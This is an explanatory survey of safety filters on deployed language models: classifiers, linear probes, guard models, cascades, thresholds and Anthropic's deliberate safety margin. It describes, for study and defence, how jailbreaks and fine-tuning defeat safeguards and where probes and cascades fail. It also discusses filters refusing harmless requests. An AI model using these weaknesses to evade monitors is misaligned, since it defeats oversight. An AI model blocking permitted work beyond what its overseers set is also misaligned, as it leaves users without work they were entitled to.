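# Safety filters on deployed language models and the rules against probing or disabling them

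## What stands between a user and a deployed model

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. The companies that run the best-known ones, such as OpenAI with its GPT models and Anthropic with Claude, place filters between the public and the model to screen requests and answers. They also keep records that help them find and close the accounts of people who misuse it. They take these precautions because a model that can help a pharmacist check a dose can also help someone else work out a poison. The filters sometimes block harmless text and let harmful text through. Outsiders can't easily establish how many of these mistakes occur, because the companies' terms generally forbid users to test the filters without permission.

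### Providers, deployers and users

The *provider* is the company that runs a model, offers access to it and writes the rules of use. OpenAI, for example, is the provider of GPT-6 Astra. A *deployer* is a business that builds its own product on a provider's model, as a publisher might build a study app for nursing students. The *user* is the person who types the request, in this example a student. Many people use a provider's own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with no deployer in between.

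The provider's *usage policy* lists forbidden and restricted uses, and the terms of service make it binding. OpenAI's policies, for example, prohibit malicious activity in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of methods for governing AI systems while they are in use, sorts threats to the controls by who poses them. A user may attack with prompts or spread queries over many false identities. A deployer may lie about which model it is running. Someone who fine-tunes a published model (retrains it on new examples) may undo its safety training.

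### One request, from the screen to the answer

The nursing student might ask the app how a certain toxin damages nerve cells. This is an ordinary exam question, but a would-be poisoner could ask it in the same words. OpenAI leaves some details of its safeguards out of its public documents to avoid helping attackers, but it and Anthropic have published enough to trace how the safeguards would handle the question.

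The provider receives the question under the publisher's account, not the student's. On OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model), a deployer can add a safety identifier for each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without affecting the rest of the app. Anthropic suggests that deployers pass along a hashed identifier, a scrambled code that distinguishes users without naming them. It also suggests that they consider requiring sign-up, and that they warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders. A more cautious deployer can restrict its users to a fixed set of prompts.

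The strictness of the later layers also depends partly on the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Vetted researchers can apply for looser treatment. But an account is evidence about a person, and only weak evidence about the purpose of one question. Logins also pass to other people, and OpenAI plans for threats that include compromised accounts of trusted users.

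The input filter comes next. It usually relies on a *safety classifier*, a trained model that scores how likely a text is to break a given rule. For example, a classifier might score how closely the student's question relates to chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once, each checking for one type of harm. Most of them are versions of Claude. Filtering out known images of child sexual abuse requires no judgement, because Anthropic computes a digital fingerprint of each uploaded picture and looks it up in a database. When a classifier flags a request, the provider can block it, add cautionary instructions for the model, or send it to a less capable model, a step known as *fallback*.

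An input filter works from the text of a request, which is often not enough to tell whether the request is harmful. Anthropic observes that legitimate penetration testing and similar security work differs from the harmful kind in who is doing it and under what authority. The text includes this information only if the user volunteers it, and what the user says may be false. A filter can also lack the expertise to recognise harm. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose filters miss harmful requests in finance, medicine and law whose danger only a specialist would notice. Its own filter, trained on material from those fields, beat a leading general one by up to 8.9% in classifying requests and 15.3% in classifying answers.

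If the question passes, the model receives it along with the deployer's instructions, usually in a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's words. The publisher's system prompt might tell the model to keep to the nursing syllabus. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) points out that such instructions cannot guarantee the behaviour they request. A model told to act as a tutor may begin well but drift from that role over a long conversation.

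The model also has *refusal training*, which makes it decline certain requests by itself. In the most common method, people judge sample answers and the provider adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. In another, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. The examples used in both methods cover only a small part of what people might say, so the model has a strong tendency to refuse these requests but doesn't always do so. It can use the conversation, including the deployer's instructions, to help interpret an ambiguous question. It usually has no information about who the user is or what they asked in earlier conversations, though OpenAI has begun to supply some of this through a component that gathers safety signals across conversations.

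A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, such as weapon-making instructions it would refuse to give if asked plainly. Providers search for jailbreaks by *red teaming*, or attacking a system to find its flaws. For example, before releasing Astra, OpenAI had four private organisations try to break its safeguards.

The word "jailbreak" has a narrow and a broad meaning in safety documents. In the robustness tests of its system card, OpenAI means prompts that defeat refusal training, and it runs those tests with the filters switched off. Anthropic means prompts that get past the safeguards, including filters. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. About one prompt in twelve therefore got past Astra's refusal training, but the test doesn't show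 how many of those the production filters would have stopped. The comparison also favors Astra somewhat, because OpenAI generated the prompts with programs instructed to jailbreak its earlier models.

An output filter checks the model's answer as it is being generated. In OpenAI's version for higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's activations, the internal numerical signals from which it produces each word. If the pattern suggests that something harmful is coming, the system stops sending text to the user. A separate check then examines the content and either blocks the answer or lets it resume. Unlike an input filter, an output filter can assess the answer itself, which is useful because a harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer, and an alarming question can lead to ordinary textbook material. But an output filter can't detect how the answer will be used later.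 A user can collect permissible pieces in different sessions, or through different accounts and products, and combine them elsewhere.

Logging and later review are meant to catch that kind of pattern. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose an influence campaign whose messages each look innocent. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic, including that of business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI may send an account that reaches a set risk level to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It can then restrict or ban the account.

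Review has the widest view but comes last, after the user has the answer. How much that delay matters depends on the harm. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past one layer because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which leaves time to notice. That reasoning does not apply well to software. Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, a single output, such as one revealing a new and critical flaw in widely used software, may be serious enough to require a response.

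### Inside the model and outside it

Refusal training and a safety filter can show a user much the same polite apology. Refusal training alters the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model writes, so the provider has to change the weights again to get a different result. A filter is a separate component that the provider can replace without changing the weights.

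Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, knowing that many of them were harmless. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, used them to prepare new training data and retrained the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks to the weaker model in its tests. All the changes it describes were to the classifier, which is separate from the model. This separation also lets Anthropic offer one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas for approved organisations. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the versions released that November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

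A filter can be a separate component and still depend on the model. OpenAI's activation classifiers rely on the internals of one particular model, so the company has to train a new set for each model.

Combining refusal training with a filter helps most when the two fail on different prompts. Astra's refusal training failed to stop 8.5% of adversarial prompts. If a hypothetical filter missed 10% of adversarial prompts and its failures were unrelated to the model's, 0.85% would get past both. If the filter missed every prompt that fooled the model, 8.5% would still get through. OpenAI therefore trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards, which makes shared failures less likely but does not rule them out.

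### Hosted and downloaded models

All of this assumes a *hosted* model, which runs on computers that the provider or a partner controls. Every request passes through those computers, so the provider can filter it, record it and refuse the next one. Some companies instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download. When someone runs such an *open-weight* model on their own machine, their requests don't go to the company that made it, so the company can't screen or log them and has no account to suspend.

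A copy of a model's weights includes its refusal training, but whoever holds the weights can remove that training. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, while controls on the platform that serves it can persist. In his survey, he rates fifteen of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement as relying on technology already in commercial use. This rating assumes a cooperative deployer and a user of low to medium skill. It also applies to the major commercial providers, and he treats models on private hardware as a gap in coverage.

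Open-weight models can still be filtered, but whoever runs them decides whether to do so. Some companies publish filters for this purpose. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, is an open-weight model that developers can run themselves to label content. Some deployers build their own. The gaming platform Roblox adapted Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to filter both requests and answers. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) explains why a ready-made filter would not do. Talk about dating may be fine in a product for adults but unacceptable in one for children, and Roblox's 25 categories include matters of little concern elsewhere, such as soliciting donations. A company like Roblox has good reason to keep its filter running, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it can leave the filter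 out.

### How the filters developed

The earliest filters for language models came from content moderation, the screening of posts and comments. In 2022, OpenAI offered its Moderation API, which sorted text sent by developers into fixed categories such as hate speech or self-harm. These classifiers were quick and easy to attach, but their makers had not designed them for long, complicated chatbot conversations, and covering a new kind of harm required new labels and new training.

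In 2023 Meta introduced Llama Guard, which used a language model as the classifier and so handled context better. The same year, the chipmaker NVIDIA introduced NeMo Guardrails, a framework in which developers write explicit rules for a conversation, such as a ban on discussing medical topics. These rules give developers close control over the situations they foresaw but do little in others.

These were mostly optional tools for developers. By 2025 the large providers were describing filters as a standard part of their own services. Anthropic described its real-time classifiers that August, and in October OpenAI (2025) described classifiers that assess text, images and audio as they arrive, alongside human reviewers. In 2026 the filters became a condition of release. Anthropic limited its first model of Fable 5's class to a small group of cyber defenders in April, and released Fable 5 to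 the public only once it judged the new safeguards strong enough. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

The published figures on these filters are mixed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards in place. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. SecureBio had OpenAI's cooperation. The four red-teaming organisations had more than an ordinary user gets, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. If the app refuses the nursing student's question, the student gets no such explanation and isn't allowed to probe the filter for one. Do the filters prevent enough harm to justify the legitimate work they obstruct? Who, apart from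 the provider and the people it invites, may test whether they do?

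## How safety classifiers are trained and arranged

How well a filter tells a nursing student's question from a poisoner's depends largely on the examples it was trained on and how much computing it uses on each request. Anthropic has published the fullest account of both, describing its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025 and a successor that uses much less computing in 2026. Google, OpenAI and several makers of freely available filters arrange their filters differently, and each arrangement has trade-offs.

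### From written rules to training examples

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to allow and content to block. The version for chemical weapons listed explaining high-school chemistry as allowed and purifying restricted chemicals as blocked. The allowed list is meant to prevent false positives, which are harmless texts that the filter flags. A classifier trained only on examples of what to block could learn to flag anything about chemistry.

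A classifier learns from labelled examples, so rules alone aren't enough to train one. The researchers generated the examples with a language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. This model wrote requests for the categories on both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals.

The researchers then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, changing the system prompts around them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. They also gave descriptions of jailbreaks to the helpful-only model and had it invent new jailbreaks. To keep false positives down, they mixed in harmless requests collected from contractors.

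A provider that works this way can respond to a new danger by editing the list and generating fresh examples, without waiting for real attacks to accumulate. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier.

### Scoring the question and the answer

The 2025 system had two classifiers, both language models that the researchers had retrained for the job. The input classifier evaluated the whole request, which was placed in a template describing the task. It was trained to block requests on forbidden topics and requests that tried to set up a code between the user and the model. The input classifier had to catch these codes because the output classifier evaluated only the answer and could not have decoded a coded reply without the request.

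The output classifier worked while the model was still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Judging a finished answer would be easier, but the user would have to wait for it.

This method complicates training. A single high score stops the answer, and the system can't reverse that decision if later text turns out to be harmless. The highest score so far therefore determines the outcome, even if the current score is lower. But a classifier trained only on its highest score learns from one token per answer, which can make training unstable. The researchers started by training on the score at every token and gradually shifted to the highest score so far, completing the change three-quarters of the way through training.

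The classifier's effectiveness also depends on the software around it. In an early prototype, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged harmful content.

### The 2025 results

Anthropic tested an improved version of its classifiers, with rules about chemical weapons, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts succeeded when the model had refusal training alone, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added.

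The 86% is weak evidence of how often Claude failed in ordinary use, or even against ordinary jailbreaks, because the researchers had discarded prompts that didn't work on a model without safety training and had included many of the most effective attacks then known. An automated grader counted an attack as successful only if, among other conditions, the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics that an unrestricted model would have covered.

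The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 from the Claude app. Anthropic says the rise was not statistically significant. According to Sharma and colleagues, it was more noticeable for questions related to chemistry, so a chemistry teacher would have had more harmless questions refused than the average suggests.

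The false-positive rate also depends on how much the rules cover. The same improved method, applied to a broader constitution for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on the app's traffic. That was still a large improvement on the prototype, which outsiders had attacked in a paid contest and which refused about 44% of traffic. To make the system usable, the researchers greatly expanded the list of allowed content, recalibrated the thresholds and varied the training examples more widely. They also built the new classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than Sonnet, which reduced the amount of computation needed.

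A provider could instruct a strong model to act as judge instead of training a classifier. The researchers tried this in three ways with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks than any of the three, with fewer extra refusals and at lower cost.

### Judging both sides of the conversation

Further testing found attacks that worked because neither the request nor the answer looked harmful when a classifier judged it alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two separate checks with an *exchange classifier*. It assesses the request first and then, as the model writes its answer, assesses the answer and request together, so it can catch a sentence that seems harmless by itself but is clearly dangerous as a reply to that request.

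The researchers found that their ordinary input classifier could do this job without special training. But it was larger than the old output classifier, and using it on every answer raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%. They then spent most of their effort reducing that cost.

The first solution was a *cascade*, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. It could be oversensitive because the user got a refusal only if the second also flagged the exchange. The final version replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, which uses even less compute.

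### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a very small classifier that takes as its input the activations that a model's layers compute as it processes text. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describe the standard kind as logistic regression on the activations of one layer. For each token it computes

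p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and then adds b. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

If a model had only two activations, 2 and −1, a probe with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1 would compute 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82 that the text is harmful. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of weights or more. Training the probe means finding weights and a constant that separate labelled examples, and it leaves the model unchanged.

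Probes need little extra computation because they reuse work the main model has already done. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. Probes are also much faster. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measured 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters (a model's weights, the usual measure of its size). A probe that shared the main model's computation added about 4 milliseconds.

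Anthropic's researchers changed the basic training method by averaging the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word could not cause a whole answer to be flagged. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, which requires it to store only one number.

The other change deals with labels that apply to an entire exchange. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and one of them then turns dangerous. Ordinary training would label the shared opening "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other, pushing the probe's estimate there towards 50%. The researchers instead gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe already scored as most harmful. The probe could then score the shared opening as harmless with little penalty, but it was penalized heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer.

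On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

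### What the new system achieved

The paper compares four systems, starting with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design:

| System | Computing cost of the classifiers (rebuilt 2025 design = 100%) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-teaming queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
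| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in compute. The new classifiers use 3.5% as much compute as the old ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts their share of the main model's compute lower, at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The two figures are consistent if the old classifiers, as rebuilt for the comparison, used about as much compute as the originals, which used 23.7% of the main model's compute, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

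The refusal rates are easier to misread because they were measured differently. The 2025 figure of 0.38 is the rise in refusals when the chemical-weapons classifiers were tested on 5,000 conversations. The 0.073% in the first row is the share of real traffic refused by a rebuilt version of that design, whose rules also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. The 0.05% in the last row comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05. Compared with the rebuilt version, the drop is about 32%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

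The vulnerability rates are based on very few cases. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the first system, two in 226,000 against the second (the exchange classifier), five in 569,000 against the third and one in 198,000 against the last. If the last system had been as vulnerable as the exchange classifier, testers would have found 1.75 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, so finding one is hardly evidence of an improvement. The researchers also changed the bounties and some of the questions during testing. The results are still some evidence that judging both sides of the conversation helped and that the savings did no obvious damage.

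### The cost of a cascade

The arithmetic behind these savings is simple. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study from Anthropic, write it as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the fraction of harmless traffic that the first stage escalates. They leave harmful traffic out of the sum because there is so little of it. Suppose that the first stage costs 2% of the main model's computing and runs on everything, while the second costs 50% and runs on the 5% of traffic escalated to it. The total is 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.045, or 4.5%. Running the second stage on everything would cost 50%. If the first stage escalated 20% of traffic instead of 5%, the total would rise to 12%.

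When few exchanges reach the second stage, the first stage uses most of the compute. In Anthropic's two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second but handled ten times as many exchanges, so it accounted for about 77% of the total. Replacing it with a probe therefore saved a lot of compute.

The second stage of a cascade can't block harmful requests that the first stage fails to escalate. If the first stage escalates 90% of harmful requests and the second blocks 95% of those, the system blocks 85.5%, and no improvement to the second stage could raise that above 90%. An attacker needs only to get past the weaker classifier. The earlier Anthropic study warned about this, even though some of its cascades scored slightly better than the strong classifier alone. On a fixed set of test prompts, a weak first stage can help by clearing harmless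 requests that the strong one would have flagged by mistake, but an attacker who adapts to the system may reverse that advantage.

OpenAI divides the work differently. Its 2025 safety documents for GPT-5 describe a fast classifier that checks whether content is related to biology and a second classifier, which uses more compute, that takes over if it is. Detecting a topic is easier than detecting a jailbreak, but the first classifier will escalate any question about a toxin, including one from a nursing student.

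*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's use of probes with two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. If a request scores below the lower threshold, it passes. If it scores above the upper one, the system treats it as an attack. A language model judges only the requests that score in between. In tests, a combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The work informed the probes that Google has since put into Gemini.

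### Where probes fall short

Google's researchers also found that the simplest probes fail badly on long texts. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that scored each prompt by its worst short stretch missed 3%. Training it only on short texts was enough to achieve this, and training on long ones cost 22 times as much. But it missed 42% of prompts that another model had disguised as stories, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

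Newer probes are more complex. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe they built for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation. Its training data marked which passages of a long session were harmful, whereas most earlier work gave each turn or conversation a single label. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a monitor.

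Some of the probe's lead may come from the labels. A language model labeled both the training and test data, so the probe, unlike Kimi K3, could have learned that model's labeling habits. The probe also lost its lead on single requests outside a longer session, where all three language models in the comparison did better at low false-positive rates. With the stricter of two settings, the probe flagged 2% of harmless cybersecurity questions and Kimi K3 flagged 0.13%, though the probe detected more of the harmful ones.

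Probes also use some computing capacity in practice. When the probe shared processors with Beam and 64 people used the system at once, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe ran on its own processor, output fell by only 0.6%, but the operator had to pay for five processors instead of four.

A probe depends on one model's internals, so even updating that model may make the probe unreliable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that providers routinely compress or retrain their models, and that nobody had systematically tested whether existing probes stay reliable afterwards. Deployers who rent a hosted model also usually have no access to its activations, though they can run the conversation through a second, open-weight model and probe that one instead. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tested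 this approach and found that classifiers working from the text were generally more accurate on complete answers. Running the second model also used much of the computation that probes normally save.

### Guard models that write a verdict

Deployers who want their own filter mostly use *guard models*, which are separate models that read the text. An older alternative is a classifier with fixed categories, such as OpenAI's Moderation API. Nandwana and colleagues also put Google's Perspective API, which screens online comments, in this older group.

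Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for most open guard models. It receives a list of hazards along with the text, writes "safe" or "unsafe", and names the categories that the text violates, as *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) explains. Google's ShieldGemma makes a similar check but outputs only a yes or no. Deployers can run guards like these alongside any language model, but most have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and they can take seconds per request without a graphics processor.

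In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) compared several of them with their own, much smaller guard. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. The last column gives the time each guard took to process a 64-token text.

| Guard model | Parameters | F1 on requests | F1 on answers | Time |
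|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 | not measured |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 | 85 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 | 426 ms |
| GLiGuard (Fastino Labs) | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 | 26 ms |

The largest model has the lowest scores, so size evidently doesn't determine performance. It is also faster than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, because it writes one token where Qwen3Guard writes several. Timings like these mean little outside the test that produced them. *RealGuard* (2026) measured Llama Guard 4 at 62 milliseconds per text, while *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which processed many texts together, measured it at about 7.

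Training a model to answer with a one-word verdict has a drawback that F1 scores don't show. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model can learn to rely on a few telltale phrases and ignore the rest of the text. In one of its examples, the verdict depended on where in the request the words "credit card details" appeared. Such guards are also overconfident, which makes it harder to choose a threshold, since a score of 0.9 should mean that the text is harmful about nine times in ten.

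In their alternative, a model estimates how probable the words would be if the text were harmful and if it were harmless, and the guard compares the two estimates to determine which label better explains the text. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard.

### Guards that take the policy as input

Retraining a guard for every deployer's rules would be expensive, so some guards accept the rules along with the text they classify. In *OwlSight* (2026), a study of monitoring methods, the tester puts a whole policy into the system prompt of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight guard. ShieldGemma has a slot for a guideline, and Llama Guard 4 accepts a custom category. But Qwen3Guard has fixed categories, so *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) used it only as a control in a test of whether guards respect written permissions.

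A guard model has to be trained to apply unfamiliar rules. Nandwana and colleagues trained Roblox's guard on more than 384,000 examples, combining several public datasets with examples of their own. They kept each dataset's categories and definitions instead of merging them into one scheme, so the model had to learn to apply whichever list it received.

The results so far are modest when the rules are complicated. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests guards on policies supplied at the time of use, at three levels. On one of its measures, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 38.6 at the first level, 2.0 at the second and 0.2 at the third. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 54.0, 35.3 and 12.9. When the benchmark evaluated rules one by one, gpt-oss-safeguard's score at the second level rose from 2.0 to 42.3. A deployer might therefore do better to check a few rules separately than to give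 the guard a whole policy, though this means running the guard several times.

Flexible guards also tend to be slower, because many of them generate reasoning before the verdict. In the tests in *Paved with True Intents*, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard generated about 137 tokens per request and took 25 milliseconds, while Llama Guard 4 generated four tokens and took 7 milliseconds. The slower guard was more accurate, with an F1 of 80.7 against 69.1, but it is a much larger model, so it's unclear from this comparison whether the reasoning made the difference.

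*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) trained the same models with and without written reasoning. At 1.24 and 3 billion parameters, the reasoning brought no measurable gain. It overturned the model's initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs and cost about 100 times as much, so there is little reason to use it in a small guard. *Paved with True Intents* reports better results from longer reasoning in a larger model. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that wrote about 194 tokens scored 83.6, against 79.1 for one that wrote 18, and took about five times as long. The two versions were also trained differently, so the extra writing may not explain the whole gain.

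### Small encoders

GLiGuard is an *encoder*, a model that processes a whole text at once and assigns labels to it without generating words. Its input lists the possible labels, followed by the text. In a single pass, it scores whether the text is safe, which of 14 kinds of harm it involves and which of 11 jailbreak techniques it uses. A guard that writes out its verdict has to produce these results one after another.

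A deployer can choose which of these checks to run and how to combine them. Each added check can catch more attacks but can also flag more harmless requests. In the standard setup, GLiGuard flags a request if either the safety check or the harm categories indicate a problem. This raised the average F1 on requests from 87.0 to 87.7, but on a benchmark built from OpenAI's moderation data, F1 fell from 73.0 to 69.0 because of additional false positives. Adding the jailbreak check lowered the score on that benchmark further, to 66.9.

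GLiGuard gives up some accuracy for its speed. On answers to questions that only sound dangerous, it scored 74.3, while Qwen3Guard scored 92.1. Its developers list sensitivity to harmless trigger words among the problems they still need to fix. Deployers can also only choose from the checks it supports and can't give it a written policy of their own to follow.

Another family of small encoders with the same name shows a similar pattern. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports 0.019 seconds per request for its fastest version, compared with 0.744 seconds for WildGuard, a guard model that generates its verdicts as text. The larger models still performed better at judging answers and in languages other than English.

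## Where the line is drawn and what happens to a flagged request

A safety classifier produces a score, and the provider sets the *threshold*, the score at which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones.

### Why most flags are false

The *detection rate* is the share of harmful requests that a filter flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful. If h is the share of all requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

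precision = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Suppose a provider receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter flags 99 of those. Even with a false positive rate of 0.05%, the filter also flags about 500 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about 17% of its flags are correct. With a false positive rate of 0.38%, it flags about 3,800 harmless requests, and the share of correct flags falls to about 2.5%.

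The two rates are the refusal rates that Anthropic advertises for its 2026 and 2025 classifiers. Some of those refusals may be correct, but they barely affect the rates if harmful requests are this rare. We assumed that 100 in a million requests are harmful. If only 10 in a million were, precision at the lower rate would be about 2%.

Catching more of the harmful requests would barely raise precision, because a filter that caught all 100 would add only one correct flag to the 99. Removing 85% of the 500 false flags would leave 75 and raise precision to 57%. Low precision also limits what a provider can reasonably do about a single flag. At 17% precision, closing every flagged account would shut out about five innocent users for each guilty one.

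### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A standard rule from decision theory gives the best threshold for known costs. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful request through and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Answering the request has an expected cost of p × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Blocking is therefore better when

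p > F / (F + M)

If blocking a harmless request is as bad as allowing a harmful one, the system should block requests that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. If allowing a harmful request is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%. If it is a million times as bad, the threshold drops to about one in a million. That is below the average risk in the example, where one request in 10,000 is harmful, so the system should block everything except requests whose wording makes them much safer than average. A question about French verbs would pass easily, but one about proteins might be blocked.

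The p in this rule is usually much lower than the classifier's score. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier, trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, gives a request a score of 0.9. Text like this is nine times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. But if harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, the probability of harm is 9 / (9 + 9,999), or about 0.09%. Blocking the request makes sense only if a miss is more than about 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm.

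The harm from allowing a malicious request (M) and the harm from blocking a legitimate one (F) are hard to estimate. M should include only the harm that blocking the request would prevent, which is small if the attacker can get the same help from a textbook or another company's model. F should include abandoned work and lost customers. The provider estimates both, although its users bear much of F and people who have never used the model may bear most of M.

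### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic judged M to be very high for its most capable model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a *safety margin*, a band of requests that the filter deliberately blocks even though they are probably harmless. Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026 with a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model. For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published the categories behind it:

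| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filter was supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
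| Benign | Debugging, patching, analysing logs | Allow, with some false positives |

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If an attacker's prompt gets slightly past the boundary, the model may produce only something from the margin, such as routine defensive work.

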